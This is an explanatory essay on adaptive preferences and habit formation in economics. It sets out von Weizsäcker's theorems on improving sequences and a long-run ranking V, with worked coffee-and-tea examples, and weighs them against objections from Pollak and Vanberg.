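| Month | Linear rule, starting at 0 | Linear rule, starting at 1 | S-shaped rule, starting at 0.4 | S-shaped rule, starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
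| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| In the long run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

With the linear rule, every history converges to 0.4, because each month halves the distance to it. A woman who had never bought coffee and one who had never bought anything else would end up with the same habits. Experience created this shared taste, as it may have done for Ana in the first section, but an experimenter might take the result for strong evidence that both women had discovered the same underlying preference.

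With the S-shaped rule, a share of one half also stays the same from month to month, but any small change moves the woman towards drinking only tea or only coffee. Near one half, any difference in her share grows by about half each month. If a free bag of coffee raises her coffee share from 0.49 to 0.51, it changes what she drinks for the rest of her life. With the linear rule, the effect of the same gift would shrink to a thousandth of her budget within five months.

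### Improvements that never circle back

At fixed prices, a person under either rule eventually makes consistent choices. It is harder to say whether her choices at different prices fit a single ordering, because each change in prices changes what she buys and so what she likes. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took up this question in 1971 and developed his answer most fully in his 2013 paper, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*.

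He assumes that if someone keeps consuming the same basket, her tastes approach those the basket induces. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x while used to x, she also prefers y to x when she is used to y. With adaptive preferences, a man in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after he has moved there. Fixed preferences are a special case of adaptive preferences.

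Such a person may also prefer whatever she has. She would keep x if she were used to x, or y if she were used to y, much like most people in Knetsch's classroom experiment. We then can't tell which is better for her by asking her once. Von Weizsäcker instead looks at improving sequences, in which the person prefers each new basket to the last one, judging by the tastes that the last one induced. He asks whether one such sequence can lead from x to y, and whether another can lead back.

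Adaptive preferences do not prevent a circle by themselves. In an example of his with three options, which could be Tom's three fruits, a woman's ranking depends on what she is used to eating:

| Used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Apples | Orange, apple, pear |
| Oranges | Pear, orange, apple |
| Pears | Apple, pear, orange |

Her preferences are adaptive, because whenever she switches from one fruit to another, she still prefers the new fruit once she is used to it. But she moves from apples to oranges to pears and back to apples, and a trader could charge her for every step. Unlike Tom, she has a complete and transitive ordering at every moment, so a test done in a single afternoon would show no inconsistency.

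Von Weizsäcker's first theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen. It applies to goods that come in continuously variable quantities, which excludes the three fruits. Preferences must be adaptive and must also meet three conditions:

- Continuity: a slight change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not overturn a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: the person always prefers a basket with more of everything.
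- Regularity: take two different tastes, and for each one draw the curve of all the baskets that the person likes exactly as much as a given basket. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, he also requires that if she can improve from x to z by way of y, she can do so by way of some mixture of x and z.

The general proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Suppose we could measure satisfaction on a scale that stayed comparable as tastes changed, and that people were most satisfied with a basket once they were used to it. Write U(y | x) for the satisfaction that y gives someone used to x. If she moves from x to y because she prefers it, then

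U(y | y) ≥ U(y | x) > U(x | x).

Every step therefore raises her satisfaction with what she is used to, so she can never return to where she began. No such scale exists for the woman with the three fruits, because her choices lead back to the fruit she started with, and the scale would have to rise at every step yet end at its starting value.

These results assume that tastes adjust completely after one period. To cover gradual adjustment, he also assumes that a fixed basket never becomes less satisfying as the person gets used to it.

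### Are preferences adaptive?

As evidence, von Weizsäcker points to the tendency of people who bought more of something in the past to buy more of it now. He counts this tendency as support for his theory even though it can have many causes. Someone who used a vacuum cleaner last month will probably use it again because she owns one. A customer who tries a new product and is satisfied with it keeps buying it, and people stay in a flat because moving is expensive. The cause does not matter to him because he wants to respect people's choices whatever their cause. But the tendency is weak evidence that consumption changes tastes, because learning and the cost of switching would produce it too.

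He also argues that the opposite kind of preference, an anti-adaptive one, could not last. Suppose a man sells his piano for €500 and, once it is gone, wants a piano so much that he buys a similar one for €700. If he kept doing this, he would presumably notice, and over many generations people like him would have done badly. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds adaptive preferences psychologically plausible but objects to a related argument, that human behaviour would be unpredictable if preferences were anti-adaptive. Even if that is true, he responds, some other theory might explain why behaviour is predictable. Losses like the piano seller's may also, as with money pumps, be too rare in ordinary life to teach people much.

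### A ranking across changes of taste

The second theorem gives conditions under which improving sequences define a ranking. It again assumes continuity and non-satiation, and adds that no improving sequence leads back to where it started. It also assumes that, for any prices and budget, long-run demand settles on one basket regardless of the person's initial preferences. There is then a function V such that an improving sequence leads from x to y if and only if V(y) is greater than V(x). In the long run, the person chooses at different prices as if she always maximised V. It also follows that her preferences are adaptive.

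A special case of his example with two goods shows how V works. A woman drinks c coffees and t teas a week, and is used to drinking r coffees for every tea. She prefers whichever basket has the lower score on

r/c + 1/t,

so the more she is used to coffee, the more she minds having little of it. Suppose she is used to 5 of each, which makes r equal to 1. A week with 12 coffees and 3 teas scores 0.42 against 0.40 for what she has now, so she turns it down. She would accept 7 coffees and 4 teas, which scores 0.39. Once she is used to that, r is 1.75. The 12 coffees and 3 teas now score 0.48 against 0.50, so she accepts them.

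In this example, V is c × t. It rises from 25 to 28 to 36, so she will never accept a series of steps that leads back to 5 of each.

Her long-run response to prices is also larger than her immediate one. When coffee and tea cost the same, she settles on one coffee per tea, provided she starts out drinking some of both. If the price of coffee drops to a quarter of the price of tea, she buys 2 coffees per tea in the first month, then 2.8, then 3.4, approaching 4. An economist who measured only her first month would badly underestimate the long-run effect of a tax on coffee.

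Other people's habits may not produce a function like V. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that he had proved his 1971 result for only two goods, and that many theorists doubted it could extend to more. Pollak (1976) gave a counterexample to the wider conjecture in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*. He studied linear habits, with spending on each good rising in a straight line with income. Here, a single utility function can account for long-run demand only if that demand could also come from a person whose monthly utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good.

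Von Weizsäcker's 2013 theorem avoids this objection by assuming more. If both results are correct, Pollak's counterexample must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. So even if each person's habits settle in the same place whatever their history, their choices at different prices may not fit any preference ordering.

### When the starting point decides

The theorem assumes, rather than shows, that people with different histories end up alike. Von Weizsäcker also considers the case where long-run demand depends on initial preferences, as it does under the S-shaped rule. He says he can still derive the function V, at least for two goods, if no improving sequence returns to its starting point, but he does not give the proof.

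Even if people shared one function V, they could make different choices. Two women with the same budget could settle on different baskets, one of which ranks higher on V. The woman with the lower-ranked basket is used to it and prefers it to any other she can afford. An improving sequence leads from her basket to the better one, but its early steps cost more than her budget. She could borrow to pay for them, then stop at a basket that is better than her original one and costs slightly less than her budget, and use the savings to repay the loan. He thinks few people would realise they could do this.

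His political example is health care. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for it. He suspects that the three systems rank differently on V. If so, two of the countries could improve by switching, but none would vote to switch.

Sellers can take advantage of this. Under the S-shaped rule, a coffee company needs only to push a customer's coffee share past one half, and habit will then raise it further. We cannot tell from the rule whether she is better off with coffee or tea. If tea ranks higher under V, von Weizsäcker would consider the company's advertising illegitimate, because it keeps her at a worse resting point than the one she would otherwise have reached. He does not object to persuasive advertising in general, since he sees no reason to treat the tastes people had before an advertisement as truer than the tastes they have after it.

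### Whose preference is the long-run ranking?

The coffee drinker never ranks combinations of drinks by V. V ranks 4 coffees and 9 teas, 6 of each, and 9 coffees and 4 teas equally, because the number of coffees times the number of teas is 36 in each case. She is indifferent between the first two only when she is used to two coffees for every three teas, and between the last two only when she is used to three coffees for every two teas, so no single habit makes her indifferent among all three.

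*The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index* (Pollak, 1975) argues that a function like V has no significance for welfare even when it exists. Pollak compares it to a utility function that happens to fit a market's total demand. Such a function is a convenient summary of what people buy, but nobody has the preferences it describes.

Pollak's main objection is that if the coffee drinker accepts two small changes but refuses the same change made all at once, this shows only that she does not understand how her habits work. A person may come to love artichokes or to need cigarettes by accepting a few more each month. Someone who understood her habits would compare whole lives, including the tastes she would have in each. She might then eat many artichokes from the start and never smoke.

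We might try to avoid the small steps by asking how satisfied the coffee drinker would be with each basket once she was used to it. Pollak notes that the answer depends on the scale we use for satisfaction, which her choices do not reveal. With her original score, a basket she is used to always scores 2/t, as if only tea mattered. If we first divide the score by √r, such a basket scores 2/√(ct), which gives the same ranking as V. Dividing by √r changes none of her choices, because r is the same for all the baskets she compares at any one time.

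Vanberg worries about how governments might use V. An economist who believes that 12 coffees and 3 teas are truly better for her could recommend imposing them on her, even though she would refuse them today. Von Weizsäcker says he wants to respect individual choice, but Vanberg points out that an economist who thinks people should simply be free to choose doesn't need a single correct ranking.

To connect V to what people want, von Weizsäcker assumes that they would rather follow an improving sequence than stay where they are, as long as they expect it not to circle back. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for drinking and smoking.

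Von Weizsäcker has a good reply to part of this. Pollak's standard requires people to foresee how every purchase will change their tastes, which von Weizsäcker considers plainly unrealistic. If we required such foresight, we couldn't even say that a woman is better off when her income rises and prices stay the same, because her tastes may change as she spends the money. V is instead based on judgements that people do make, one step at a time.

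V also reflects more than a fondness for whatever one has. Someone used to 12 coffees and 3 teas does not want to go back to 5 of each. If she did, going back would be an improvement, and the sequence of improvements would form a cycle. So if V ranks y above x, people used to y do not want to return to x, though people used to x may refuse to jump to y. This gives a government some reason to let people try y for a while, but it does not justify forcing y on them, and their contentment afterwards may be a kind of resignation. Von Weizsäcker himself relates adaptive preferences to the philosopher Jon Elster's "sour grapes", in which people play down what they cannot have.

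Cigarettes are a harder case for von Weizsäcker. In Pollak's story, a non-smoker becomes a smoker through steps she prefers at the time. Von Weizsäcker suggests that quitting may also be an improvement path, even if the smoker needs help to follow it. If both are right about the same person, her improving sequences form a circle, and V does not exist for her. He can avoid this problem if something other than her own preferred steps, such as advertising, made her a smoker. The theory may therefore fail for goods that people drift into using and then struggle to give up, which are the goods on which a government would most like guidance.

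Economists who only want to predict demand can ignore most of this dispute. Pollak accepts that, where a long-run utility function exists, it fully describes long-run demand. More recent work, such as *Income and Price Effects in Intertemporal Consumer Problems*, separates people's immediate responses to prices from their long-run responses. It then divides each into the effect of being richer or poorer and the effect of one good becoming cheaper relative to another.

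A defender of Plott's hypothesis might go further and claim that V is the coffee drinker's underlying preference, because V does not depend on her past and she chooses as V predicts after enough months at any given prices. This requires her habits to settle in the same place whatever her history, and she needs time to adjust again after every price change. The claim also stretches the word "preference". When she is used to 5 of each and refuses the 12 coffees and 3 teas, she is not mistaken about what she likes. She could not find V however long she thought about the two drinks, because V depends on how her tastes would change if she drank something else.
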